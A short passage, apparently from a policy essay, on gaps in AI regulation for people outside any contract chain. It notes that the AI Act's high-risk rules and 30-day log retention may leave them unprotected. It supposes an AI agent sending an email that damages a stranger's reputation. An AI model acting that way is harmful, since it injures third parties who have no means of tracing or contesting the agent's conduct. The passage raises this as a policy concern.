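The limited scope of the rules matters most for people who don't have a contract with anyone in the chain. A business customer can demand better logs before it signs, and a broker's customer can rely on the SEC. Someone whose reputation suffers because of an email from a stranger's agent has neither protection, and the agent probably won't be high-risk under the AI Act. She may not be able to find out which company ran the agent before a 30-day log is deleted.
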